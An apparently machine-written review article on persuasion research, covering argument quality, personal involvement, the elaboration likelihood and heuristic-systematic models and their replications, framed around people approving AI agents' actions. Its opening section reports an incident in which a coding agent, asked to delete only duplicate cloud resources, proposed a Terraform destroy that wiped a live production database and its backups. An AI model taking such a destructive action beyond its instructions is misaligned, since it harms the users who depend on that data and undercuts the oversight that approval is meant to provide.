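# Stakes, personal involvement and sensitivity to argument quality

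## How researchers measure whether people weigh arguments

In the psychology of persuasion, sensitivity to argument quality is how much more people agree with a message that gives good reasons than with one that gives poor reasons for the same conclusion. Since about 1980, social psychologists have reported that this sensitivity depends on involvement, the motivational state of someone to whom an issue matters. They say involved people examine the reasons, while others tend to rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of reasons. Two theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, offer explanations for this pattern. The experiments behind them used messages from one person to another, but the same question now arises when someone decides whether to allow an action that an AI system has given reasons for.

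One such decision went wrong on the night of 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website. A setup error had created duplicate cloud resources, and Grigorev told the agent to delete only those. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he recounts that the agent then proposed using the destroy command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform had created the resources, so the agent said removing them this way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let the command run. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an old copy of Terraform's record of what it manages, which listed his live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of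 student work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the incident, Grigorev explains that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so his approval consisted of seeing the proposal and not stopping it. He did not always defer to the agent, since he had earlier overruled its advice to keep the new site's infrastructure separate. He may have examined the argument for the destroy command and found it sound, given what he knew, or he may equally have accepted it because it sounded like something a competent assistant would say. His approval would look the same in either case, and persuasion researchers have spent decades devising ways to tell the two apart.

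### Attitudes, arguments and cues

Most of this research measures attitudes, whereas an approver's decision is an act. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a policy, a product or another person. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use "persuasion" to mean any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. A typical experiment gives people a message and then asks them to mark on a numbered scale how much they agree with its conclusion. People do not always act in line with the attitudes they report. Tormala and Rucker cite a 1934 study of American hotel and restaurant owners, whose stated attitudes to serving a Chinese couple were far more negative than their conduct when such a couple arrived. Applying findings about attitudes to approvals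 therefore requires inferring behaviour from attitudes.

Petty and Cacioppo define an argument broadly, as any information in a message that lets a person evaluate the message's subject on the dimensions central to that person. A cue is a feature of the situation that can change an attitude without the person thinking through the arguments. Whether something is an argument or a cue depends partly on the reader. Their example is an imaginary cigarette advertisement that pictures a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand. For a smoker over fifty who worries about tar, the reasons can be arguments if they deal with health. For a teenager who does not smoke, the number of reasons is a cue if the list's length alone creates a passing liking for the brand, as it may. The scenery is relevant information for a teenage smoker who cares about image, but merely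 pleasant for an older non-smoker. Similarly, an AI system's page-long justification might win approval through its content or its length.

### Conflicting results in the 1970s

Researchers developed the two models after a discouraging run of inconsistent results. Many experiments had tested how the speaker, message and audience affect persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo observed that nearly every variable studied increased persuasion in some situations, decreased it in others and made no difference in the rest. In 1977 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif complained of a "reigning confusion" in the field.

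Studies of source expertise gave conflicting results, although common sense and Aristotle agree that an expert should persuade better than a non-expert. A 1953 study found that experts did persuade better, and a 1978 study found that the more expert source could do worse. Petty and Cacioppo cite a 1970 study by Rhine and Severance as their example of no effect. Shelly Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, reads that study more closely. She notes that the source's credibility affected persuasion when involvement was low but had no significant effect when it was high. On that reading, part of the confusion came from asking whether expertise persuades rather than for whom and under what conditions.

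### Two models of how people process a message

Petty and Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in seven postulates. The first two are that people want to hold correct attitudes, and that how much thought they are willing or able to give a message varies with the person and the situation. Petty and Cacioppo call this thought elaboration. A person who elaborates thinks carefully about the information relevant to an issue, relates the arguments to existing knowledge and draws conclusions about their merits. Elaboration ranges along a continuum from no thought about the arguments to scrutiny of every one. Attitude change near the high end follows the central route, and change that rests on cues follows the peripheral route.

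A person's place on the continuum depends on their motivation and ability, and careful scrutiny requires both. Motivation depends on such things as the personal relevance of the topic, a warning that someone intends to persuade, and how much the person generally enjoys thinking. Ability depends on background knowledge, freedom from distraction and whether the message is intelligible. A highly motivated reader who cannot follow the arguments may have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. On this model, an approver who cares a great deal about the outcome but does not understand the system at issue is therefore still likely to go by who or what is asking.

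Elaboration is also narrower than mental effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied the subject and tests each option against what she knows. The other hasn't studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer or that "c" has already come up twice. The second student may think hard, but about exams in general rather than the question.

The remaining postulates describe what particular variables do. A variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or alter the amount or direction of elaboration. When it increases elaboration in a relatively objective way, the merits of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones both become more apparent. Elaboration can also be biased, so that a person generates mainly favourable or mainly unfavourable thoughts whatever the arguments are worth. The authors contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who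 want the best loan and do not care which bank provides it, with parents deciding whether their own children are delinquents. According to the sixth postulate, cues become relatively more important as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny increases. According to the seventh, people who change their minds through the central route keep the new attitude for longer, are harder to argue out of it and are more likely to act on it.

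These postulates can accommodate all of the findings on expertise. Expertise should raise agreement among people who are not examining the arguments and matter less to people who are. If an expert's name leads people to read more closely and the arguments are weak, it should lower agreement. A model this flexible could explain almost any result after the fact. It is testable only when researchers can establish how much people are elaborating without inferring it from the outcome, so they manipulate motivation or ability directly.

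Chaiken independently reached a similar position. In the heuristic-systematic model, people who receive a message want to know whether its conclusion is valid, and they can judge this in two ways. Systematic processing, which is nearly equivalent to elaboration, means working through the arguments. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to a cue. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives examples such as "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness". People learn such rules from experience, and a rule influences a judgement only if it comes to mind and the person considers it reliable.

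Chaiken treats the choice between examining a message systematically and relying on simple rules as a trade-off between reliability and effort. Rules take little effort, but someone who relies on them too heavily will accept some conclusions that scrutiny would have shown to be wrong and reject others that it would have shown to be right. Chaiken therefore expects people to examine a message systematically when an accurate judgement seems important, because the topic matters to them personally or because their opinion will affect themselves or others, as a juror's verdict does. Later versions of the model express the trade-off through a sufficiency threshold, the degree of confidence a person wants before they stop examining a message.

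Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who went on to criticise the division into two modes, identify that division as the fundamental feature both models share. In both models, careful processing depends on motivation and ability together, and arguments should count for more, and cues for less, as involvement rises. Relying on cues is not considered foolish in either model, because nobody has time to scrutinise every message and experts are often right.

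Chaiken and Ledgerwood argue that the heuristic-systematic model allows two kinds of processing to operate together, whereas the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. The latter claim seems too strong for the 1986 postulates, in which cues become only "relatively less important" as scrutiny grows. Both models remain in wide use. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) describes them as the most popular psychological approaches to how users form attitudes when they talk with conversational agents.

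### Sensitivity and the cue effect

To test the shared prediction, researchers write two versions of a message that argue for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak. They usually test the arguments on other readers first to determine which are strong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong message as one that draws mainly favourable thoughts from people told to think about it, while a weak message draws mainly unfavourable ones. The researchers then attribute each version to an expert or a non-expert source and vary involvement. In a 1981 experiment, for example, students heard a recorded proposal for exams that either would or would not affect them. Researchers randomly assign participants to the combinations, so the groups should differ on average only in what the researchers have varied.

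Two quantities summarise the results at any given level of involvement:

sensitivity to argument quality = mean agreement with strong arguments − mean agreement with weak arguments

cue effect = mean agreement when the source is an expert − mean agreement when the source is not

The core prediction is an interaction, meaning that the size of one variable's effect depends on the level of another. High involvement should increase sensitivity to argument quality and reduce the cue effect. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They use a scale from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree) and groups of equal size.

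| Involvement | Strong, expert | Strong, non-expert | Weak, expert | Weak, non-expert | Average agreement | Sensitivity | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| High | 7.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Average agreement is the same in both rows, but people in the first row respond mostly to the source and people in the second mostly to the arguments. The table also shows how involvement could produce contradictory findings in older studies. A researcher who happened to use a strong message from a non-expert would conclude that involvement increases persuasion (agreement rises from 4.8 to 6.8), while one who used a weak message from an expert would conclude that involvement reduces it (agreement falls from 6.0 to 4.0). Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain the earlier conflict in much the same way.

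Agreement alone is not evidence of thought. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but careful readers of mostly harmless commands could produce that figure as easily as people clicking from habit. The two groups would differ in how they respond to bad reasons. Handley and Runnion (2011) note that researchers take the effect of argument quality on attitudes as evidence that people have considered the arguments with some effort. This evidence concerns groups. Nobody can measure how sensitive Grigorev's decision was to argument quality, because he saw one justification once, and we don't know what he would have done with a worse one.

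Low sensitivity to argument quality may mean that people did not think about the message, that they could not follow it, or that they thought in a biased way and found fault with strong and weak arguments alike. Researchers therefore often add more direct measures of thinking. In the first of her 1980 experiments, Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator argued, for instance, that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. The students then had three minutes to list their thoughts. Two raters independently sorted these by whether they concerned the message or the speaker, and by whether they were positive, negative or neutral. Chaiken also asked the students to recall the arguments, and the experimenter secretly timed their reading.

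Some recent studies use a method similar to thought lists, requiring people to write down why they accept an AI system's suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students justified accepting or rejecting writing suggestions that contained deliberate flaws. Those who accepted them mostly wrote brief endorsements with no specific rationale. Some cited a general principle without checking whether it suited their text, and some repeated the rationale that came with the suggestion. Students who rejected a suggestion built on an invalid inference mostly identified the error. A written reason can therefore reveal scrutiny when it refers to something specific in the suggestion, but people can also give a reason without scrutinizing the suggestion.

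## The central finding and its replications

People who care about an issue also tend to know more about it and hold firmer opinions, so a researcher who simply compared them with people who do not care could not tell which difference mattered. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann credited Apsler and Sears with a way around this problem. In 1968, Apsler and Sears randomly assigned students to be told that the same proposed change in university rules would take effect either while they were still enrolled or only after they had graduated. The best-known experiments on involvement and argument quality use versions of this method.

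### The exam experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) applied the method to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students sat in separate cubicles and believed they were rating the broadcast quality of policy statements for a campus radio station. They read that a new chancellor wanted recommendations for changes at the university. Half read that the changes would begin the following year, and half read that they would begin in ten years. Each student then listened over headphones as the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

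The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, which the researchers had chosen by testing a larger pool on other people. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The researchers also told some students that the statement was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school.

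The students rated the exam on two scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to standard scores and averaged them. On this index, zero is roughly the average rating and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread. The first four columns of figures below are the group means. The last three can be calculated from those means if the groups are weighted equally.

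| Exam would begin | Strong, expert | Strong, non-expert | Weak, expert | Weak, non-expert | Average agreement | Sensitivity | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

Among students who expected the exam next year, agreement averaged 0.625 after strong arguments and −0.48 after weak ones, a difference of about 1.11. In the ten-year group, the averages were 0.14 and −0.195, a difference of about 0.34. The source had a larger effect in the ten-year group, where replacing the high-school class with the Carnegie Commission raised agreement by about 0.71, compared with about 0.12 in the next-year group. Average agreement hardly differed between the two groups.

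The statistical support is weaker than these contrasts suggest. An F statistic compares the variation associated with an effect with the variation expected by chance. Petty and colleagues obtained F = 6.05 for the interaction between relevance and argument quality, and F = 3.92 for the one between relevance and source expertise. In a sample of this size, F has to exceed about 3.91 to pass the conventional 5% threshold, so the expertise result barely passed. These statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.4 for the increase of 0.77 in sensitivity, and one from almost zero to about 1.2 for the fall in the cue effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the two changes than for their size.

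Students in the ten-year group who heard weak arguments agreed significantly more with the Carnegie Commission than with the high-school class. Among those who heard strong arguments, the difference between the sources was smaller and not statistically significant. Another 18 students gave their opinions without hearing any message, and averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight experimental groups agreed significantly more than these students did. Both had heard strong arguments for an exam due next year, one group from the Commission and the other from the high-school class.

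Relevance did not change how much the students remembered. They recalled an average of 4.2 strong arguments or 3.2 weak ones, and neither the date of the exam nor the source affected those numbers. Recall was also almost unrelated to agreement. Petty and colleagues infer that argument quality works through how people evaluate arguments rather than how well they memorise them. Asking an approver to repeat a justification may therefore not show whether they assessed it or merely took it in.

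Petty and colleagues suggest two reasons why relevance should increase the weight of arguments. A correct opinion is more useful, and easier to defend, when the issue affects the person holding it. People also tend to have a better framework for thinking about matters that affect them. In this experiment, random assignment should have given both groups similar knowledge of the exam proposal, so the result probably reflects motivation more than ability. However, the researchers allow that telling people a message concerns them may bring to mind knowledge that helps them judge it.

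The stakes were mild. Students rated how likely the university was to introduce the exam while they were enrolled, on a scale from 1 to 11. The next-year group averaged only 5.5, slightly below the midpoint, and the ten-year group averaged 2.7. Their opinions also had no influence on the policy. The researchers had told them that their views were being recorded because those views might affect how they rated the broadcast. "High involvement" in this experiment therefore means that students thought an inconvenient exam might affect them, which is different from the position of an approver who can stop an action and may have to answer for the result.

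### Earlier experiments and the razor advertisement

The 1981 exam experiment built on Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 paper, *Issue involvement can increase or decrease persuasion by enhancing message-relevant cognitive responses*. As Petty and colleagues summarise the earlier work, when an issue was personally important, people's thoughts about a message correlated more closely with their acceptance of it, and argument quality had more effect. There was less evidence for the other half of the prediction, that cues gain influence as involvement falls, so the exam experiment also varied the source.

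Not every early test gave the expected result. In an experiment reported in 1980, Petty and Cacioppo varied the arguments in a shampoo advertisement, the attractiveness of its endorsers, and whether the shampoo would be sold locally. As predicted, argument quality mattered more when people expected to be able to buy the shampoo. But the endorsers' looks mattered just as much to those people as to everyone else. Petty and colleagues suggested that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. This is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

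They therefore designed the 1983 experiment around a product for which the endorsers' appeal would not count as evidence. They gave 160 Missouri undergraduates a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. In the high-relevance condition, students expected to choose a brand of disposable razor as a gift for taking part, and read that Edge would soon be test-marketed in their city. In the low-relevance condition, the gift was toothpaste and the test market was on the East Coast. The endorsers were either two well-known athletes or two ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California. Among other things, the strong advertisement claimed that the blade gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and the weak one claimed that the razor "floats in water with a minimum of rust".

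The students rated the razor from −4 to +4. The summary columns below are again calculated as if the groups were equal in size. The cue effect is the average rating with celebrity endorsers minus the average with ordinary citizens.

| Gift offered | Strong, celebrity | Strong, citizen | Weak, celebrity | Weak, citizen | Average rating | Sensitivity | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
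| Toothpaste | 1.85 | 0.96 | 1.21 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Razor | 1.80 | 1.98 | −1.36 | −1.10 | 0.33 | 3.12 | −0.22 |

Students who expected to choose a razor responded to the arguments more than three times as strongly as those who expected toothpaste. The interaction between relevance and argument quality (F = 18.47) was much clearer than in the exam experiment, and the interaction between relevance and the endorsers (F = 5.94) was also clearer, but by less. The students who expected toothpaste still showed a statistically significant sensitivity to the arguments, at 0.86. The endorsers had a small negative effect on the students who expected a razor, but it was not significant.

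The experiment also asked students how likely they would be to buy the razor, which is a little closer to behaviour than a rating of the product but still only a report of what they thought they would do. Strong arguments raised this stated likelihood, more so when relevance was high, while the endorsers had no effect on it. Ratings of the razor predicted buying intentions better in the high-relevance group (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.36 in the low-relevance group), although the difference between the correlations fell slightly short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

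The more direct measure of thinking did not support the interpretation. When asked to list the thoughts they had had while looking at the Edge advertisement, students listed an average of only 1.18 about the product. Neither relevance nor argument quality changed the number or kind of thoughts they listed. Petty and colleagues point out that the students did this after seeing all twelve advertisements and may have forgotten their thoughts by then. That may be right, but it leaves the pattern of ratings as the main evidence that students given a stake in the choice thought harder about the razor.

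Relevance can also change the effect of a message's style. In another experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker phrased some of a message's points as rhetorical questions. People with little at stake, who would otherwise have thought little about the message, thought about it more. Among people with more at stake, the questions disrupted thinking already under way. If the same holds for approvals, a prompt that makes an inattentive approver examine a justification could distract a careful one.

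### Repeating the razor experiment

Few researchers have tried to repeat one of these experiments in full. In the most ambitious attempt, *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues ran the razor experiment with 218 people in Australia, 315 in the United Kingdom and 140 in the United States. They varied relevance, arguments and endorsers, as in 1983, and chose participants comparable to those in the original study. They report that only three of 27 findings replicated, and suggest that people may process advertising differently in a faster, digital world.

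That count overstates the breadth of the failure because it includes results on which the elaboration likelihood model makes no general prediction, such as whether people with more at stake like the product less on average. When relevance was high, the American participants rated the razor somewhat more favourably, which Kerr and colleagues describe as the reverse of the model's prediction. But the average across strong and weak messages depends on the particular arguments, so a different average in 2015 is not evidence against the model.

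The crucial prediction is that people become more sensitive to argument quality as relevance rises. Testing it requires participants who notice what is at stake and arguments that differ in strength. Kerr and colleagues' own checks show that their study did not fully meet these conditions.

| Check | Missouri, 1983 | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-relevance participants who recalled that the gift was a razor | 93% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
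| Participants who recognised the celebrities | 94% | 36% | 74% | 36% |
| Strong arguments rated more persuasive than weak ones | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average product rating with strong arguments minus rating with weak arguments | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

Kerr and colleagues used new arguments because they judged that the original weak claims would no longer seem relevant or persuasive. They took claims from the websites of three razor manufacturers, and a panel of experts matched these to the originals. Manufacturers are unlikely to advertise their razors with claims that customers find foolish, which may be why American and Australian participants considered the "weak" arguments about as persuasive as the "strong" ones. If people see no difference in quality between two sets of arguments, their ratings cannot show whether they are sensitive to quality, so the results from those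 two countries provide little evidence about the central prediction.

The British result is harder to dismiss, because participants there did notice the difference between the arguments. Argument quality had a significant effect on ratings when relevance was low (F = 10.29) but not when it was high (F = 0.87). Kerr and colleagues call this exactly the opposite of the 1983 finding. However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the effects differ. The interaction tests that difference directly, and it gave F = 2.57 and p = 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if the effects were really the same. The British data therefore lean against the prediction but do not show a reliable reversal.

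Sample size alone does not explain this failure, because around 315 participants would very probably be enough to detect an interaction as large as the one in either Missouri experiment. The weaker contrast between the British arguments may explain it, since it left a smaller effect for relevance to enlarge. Another possible explanation is that 30% of high-relevance participants did not remember which gift they had been promised. Kerr and colleagues doubt that weak manipulations account for everything, because some manipulations worked well in at least one country. They also cite a 1990 attempt to replicate the finding, in which Cole, Ettenson, Reinke and Schrader followed the original procedure closely with slightly different products and found little or no support for the model.

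British participants also responded unexpectedly to the endorsers, rating the razor more highly when ordinary citizens endorsed it than when celebrities did, the reverse of the original result. Relevance again altered the endorsers' effect, one of the few interactions to reappear in the United Kingdom. A cue that persuaded students in 1983 may not persuade people elsewhere. A measured cue effect of zero could therefore mean either that people are examining the arguments or that the chosen cue no longer impresses anyone.

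### Pooling the evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of any single sample or product. *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (Stiff, 1985), a doctoral dissertation that led to a journal article of the same name in 1986, was the first meta-analysis to address this question at length. Stiff gathered 31 estimates of how much supporting information affects attitudes, from 19 publications, and sorted them by the participants' involvement. Another ten estimates concerned source credibility. The figures below are average correlations corrected for measurement error, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

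| Involvement | Effect of supporting information | Effect of source credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The effect of supporting information rose steadily with involvement, as both persuasion models predict. Source credibility, however, had the most influence on people who were moderately involved, and less on those who cared little or a great deal. Stiff argued that people with little at stake process neither the arguments nor the source, those with a moderate stake process both, and those with a large stake concentrate on the arguments. On this view, people do not have to choose between the two, contrary to the elaboration likelihood model. A mildly concerned approver would then be more likely to defer than an indifferent one.

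The evidence for that peak is thin. It depends on four estimates at moderate involvement, and Stiff excluded one study partly because its result, that a more credible source persuaded people less, was inexplicable. Few of the studies manipulated involvement. For most of the studies, five doctoral students judged afterwards how involving each topic would have been for college students at the time. The measure of supporting information was also broader than argument quality. Some researchers varied whether a message contained any evidence, and others varied the number of arguments. The analysis included the 1981 and 1983 experiments, so it was not an independent check on the Missouri results.

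Petty, Kasmer, Haugtvedt and Cacioppo replied in 1987 and, according to Kerr and colleagues, attributed failures to reproduce their results mainly to researchers changing or omitting important features of the model. Stiff's criticism also does not apply to the 1986 version of the model, whose continuum allows people to respond to both arguments and cues. That version is compatible with Stiff's middle row, although it gives no particular reason to expect source credibility to have less influence on people who care less.

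In a later meta-analysis, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel examined whether a credible source has more influence on people who are less motivated or less able to think about a message. They used knowledge, repetition of the message and relevance as indicators of motivation and ability. They found the expected pattern only among people who had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message itself. This finding considerably restricts the models, which are usually taken to apply whether or not people already have an opinion. It also suggests that experienced approvers, who already have views about the kind of action proposed, may not defer more to an expert source simply because they are paying less attention.

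The broadest support for the argument-quality half of the prediction comes from Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis in *Human Communication Research*. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that it covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Carpenter studied "processing type", which includes influences on motivation and ability other than personal relevance, so a favourable average does not establish how much relevance contributes. Any meta-analysis of published work may also overstate an effect if researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments than unsuccessful ones. Some psychologists have also suspected that results differ between laboratories, since Johnson and Eagly raised the concern in 1989 that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo obtained results consistent with the model.

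### The replications of need for cognition

The largest replications concern a different source of motivation, a personality trait called need for cognition. It is the degree to which someone habitually enjoys effortful thinking. People who score highly should examine arguments even when little is at stake, so they should be more sensitive to argument quality. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported this result in 1983, again using a proposal for comprehensive exams. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, strong arguments in their study won more support than weak ones among students who scored highly, and argument strength made less difference to students who scored low.

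Evidence about need for cognition bears only indirectly on the effect of stakes. Researchers measure the trait with a questionnaire and cannot assign it at random, so people with high scores may also differ from others in education, verbal ability or other ways. An organisation could try to recruit approvers who enjoy thinking, but it could not infer from results about them that raising the stakes would make everyone else read more carefully.

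Ebersole and colleagues (2016) tested the finding in Many Labs 3, a project in which teams at about twenty universities ran the same set of experiments to see whether results change over a semester. In the combined sample of 2,365 participants, strong arguments were more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition did not alter the difference. The interaction was not significant in the combined sample (F = 0.129, p = 0.72) or at any individual site. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

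The interaction was far smaller in Many Labs 3 than in the original experiment. Its partial eta squared (the share of the variation in people's responses that an effect accounts for, once the other effects in the analysis are set aside) was 0.00005, compared with 0.17 in the original. The difference between strong and weak arguments also shrank, from 0.59 to 0.033, and was statistically significant at fewer than half of the sites. The participants therefore responded far less to argument quality than the original students had, which left a smaller effect for need for cognition to amplify.

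The procedure may have contributed. Participants had about half an hour for ten experimental tasks, including the exam proposal, and a series of questionnaires. To save time, the researchers measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the 34 in the original scale. Answers to the six questions were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect). An imprecise measure makes an interaction harder to detect, but a reliability of 0.67 should reduce the variation explained by only about a third, which is not enough by itself to turn 0.17 into almost nothing.

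Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 with a list of possible limitations of the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them experimentally the following year by comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one. Only the revised procedure produced the expected interaction between need for cognition and argument quality. The problem therefore seemed to lie in the replication rather than in the original finding.

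In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated Luttrell, Petty and Xu's comparison of the revised procedure with the Many Labs 3 version, using 1,219 participants in nine locations. With the revised procedure, they too found that people high in need for cognition were more sensitive to argument quality (p < 0.001). They did not find reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 version (p = 0.135). Luttrell, Petty and Xu's estimates of both effects fell outside the larger study's 95% confidence intervals. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend using the revised procedure, with large samples, in future work.

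Given these results, the need-for-cognition effect probably exists under suitable conditions but is probably much smaller than the 1983 experiment indicated. It is still uncertain why the effect failed to replicate in Many Labs 3. The 2017 comparison did not establish a difference between the two procedures, but there may be one that was too small or too variable to establish with that sample.

The table below shows, on a common scale, how much relevance or need for cognition changed the effect of argument quality in the main studies, with the experiments on relevance first. The researchers reported the figures for the original need-for-cognition experiment and Many Labs 3. The others are converted from the researchers' reported statistics, and those for the 2015 replications are approximate.

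| Experiment | What varied | Partial eta squared for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues, exam, 1981 | Personal relevance | 0.042 |
| Petty and colleagues, razor, 1983 | Personal relevance | 0.111 |
| Kerr and colleagues, United States, 2015 | Personal relevance | 0.001 |
| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom, 2015 | Personal relevance | 0.008, in the opposite direction |
| Kerr and colleagues, Australia, 2015 | Personal relevance | 0.005 |
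| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, 1983 | Need for cognition | 0.17 |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | Need for cognition | 0.00005 |
| Ebersole and colleagues, revised procedure, 2017 | Need for cognition | 0.024 |

The evidence against a large effect is stronger for need for cognition than for relevance. Researchers at many sites tested the trait with thousands of participants, and the best resulting estimate is about a seventh of the original. The replications of the relevance effect were smaller, and in two of the three countries the arguments did not differ enough to provide a proper test. The low estimate for need for cognition does not refute the relevance effect. However, the relevance effect may also be smaller than the early experiments suggested, since those experiments came from the same research group and period and used samples of similar size.

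Sample size matters because small experiments can detect small effects only when chance exaggerates them. Suppose relevance changes sensitivity to argument quality by about as much as need for cognition did in the 2017 follow-up. An experiment with 145 participants, like the one on the exam proposal, would then produce a significant interaction slightly less than half the time. Researchers would need about 315 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, and considerably more to estimate its size with any precision.

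## What makes an argument strong in these experiments

Kerr and colleagues' experiment revealed little about American and Australian participants because they found its strong and weak razor claims about equally persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo guarded against this problem by having test readers decide beforehand which arguments were strong. Their method helps researchers detect whether people are thinking about a message, but it doesn't show whether they are responding to sound reasoning, attractive promises or the truth. Someone approving an AI system's actions needs to tell these three apart.

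### Choosing arguments by readers' reactions

Researchers test more arguments than they need and count the favourable thoughts and objections that careful readers list for each. If one argument drew 30 favourable thoughts and 10 objections, for example, and another drew 8 and 32, the first could go into the strong message and the second into the weak one. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken note in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (2022) that coding these lists is laborious and can be subjective. Some researchers therefore use a nine-question scale instead, which includes how plausible and important the arguments seem.

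One of Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments for the comprehensive exam was based on a five-year study at Duke University, where average grades had supposedly risen by 31% since the exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. One of the weak arguments was that the exam made students more anxious. Researchers label arguments strong or weak only by how test readers react to them, so a strong argument need not be true. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that experimenters can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information".

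### Is the definition circular?

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this definition makes part of the theory automatically true. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that persuade careful thinkers, an experiment cannot discover that careful thinkers find them persuasive. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reproduces a passage in which O'Keefe compares this to finding that bachelors are unmarried. He adds that a failed experiment could not count against the theory either, because its defenders could always blame defective arguments or a defective attempt to make people think.

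The usual reply is that argument quality is only a tool for detecting thought. Areni (2003), in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, complains that researchers have treated it as "an expedient methodological tool" instead of a concept worth explaining, but the same description can serve as a defence. The pretest establishes that people who are told to think respond differently to the two messages. In the main experiment, researchers do not tell participants to think and vary only whether the issue affects them. If the gap between responses to strong and weak arguments is wider when the issue affects participants, personal relevance has had much the same effect as an instruction to think. The definition does not guarantee that result, because students could have paid as little attention to an exam due next year as to one ten years away. In Kerr and colleagues'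 British sample, the gap did not widen.

This defence works for the claim that involved people think more, but researchers must decide before the experiment what counts as an adequate difference between the messages. Otherwise they can explain away any failure. The defence also does not show what careful thinkers are good at noticing. O'Keefe argues in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995) that to show this, researchers need a standard of quality that does not depend on the messages' effects.

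O'Keefe thought the strong messages contained better arguments by ordinary standards, and that this was the most plausible reason for their success. But they differed from the weak messages in several ways, including the relevance of the evidence, the apparent self-interest of the sources and the appeal of the promised benefits. Any of these could have produced the effect. O'Keefe also expected careful readers to notice some kinds of flaw and miss others. For instance, people tend to give a single example too much weight, even when they examine a message closely.

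### Likelihood and desirability

Most of the arguments in these experiments say that a proposal will have some consequence. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated how likely the consequence is from how desirable it would be, which the pretest combines. They call these argument strength and argument valence, but "likelihood" and "desirability" are harder to confuse with the labels "strong" and "weak".

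They drew partly on the work of Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who model an attitude as a sum over the consequences a person has in mind:

attitude = sum of (likelihood of each consequence × desirability of that consequence)

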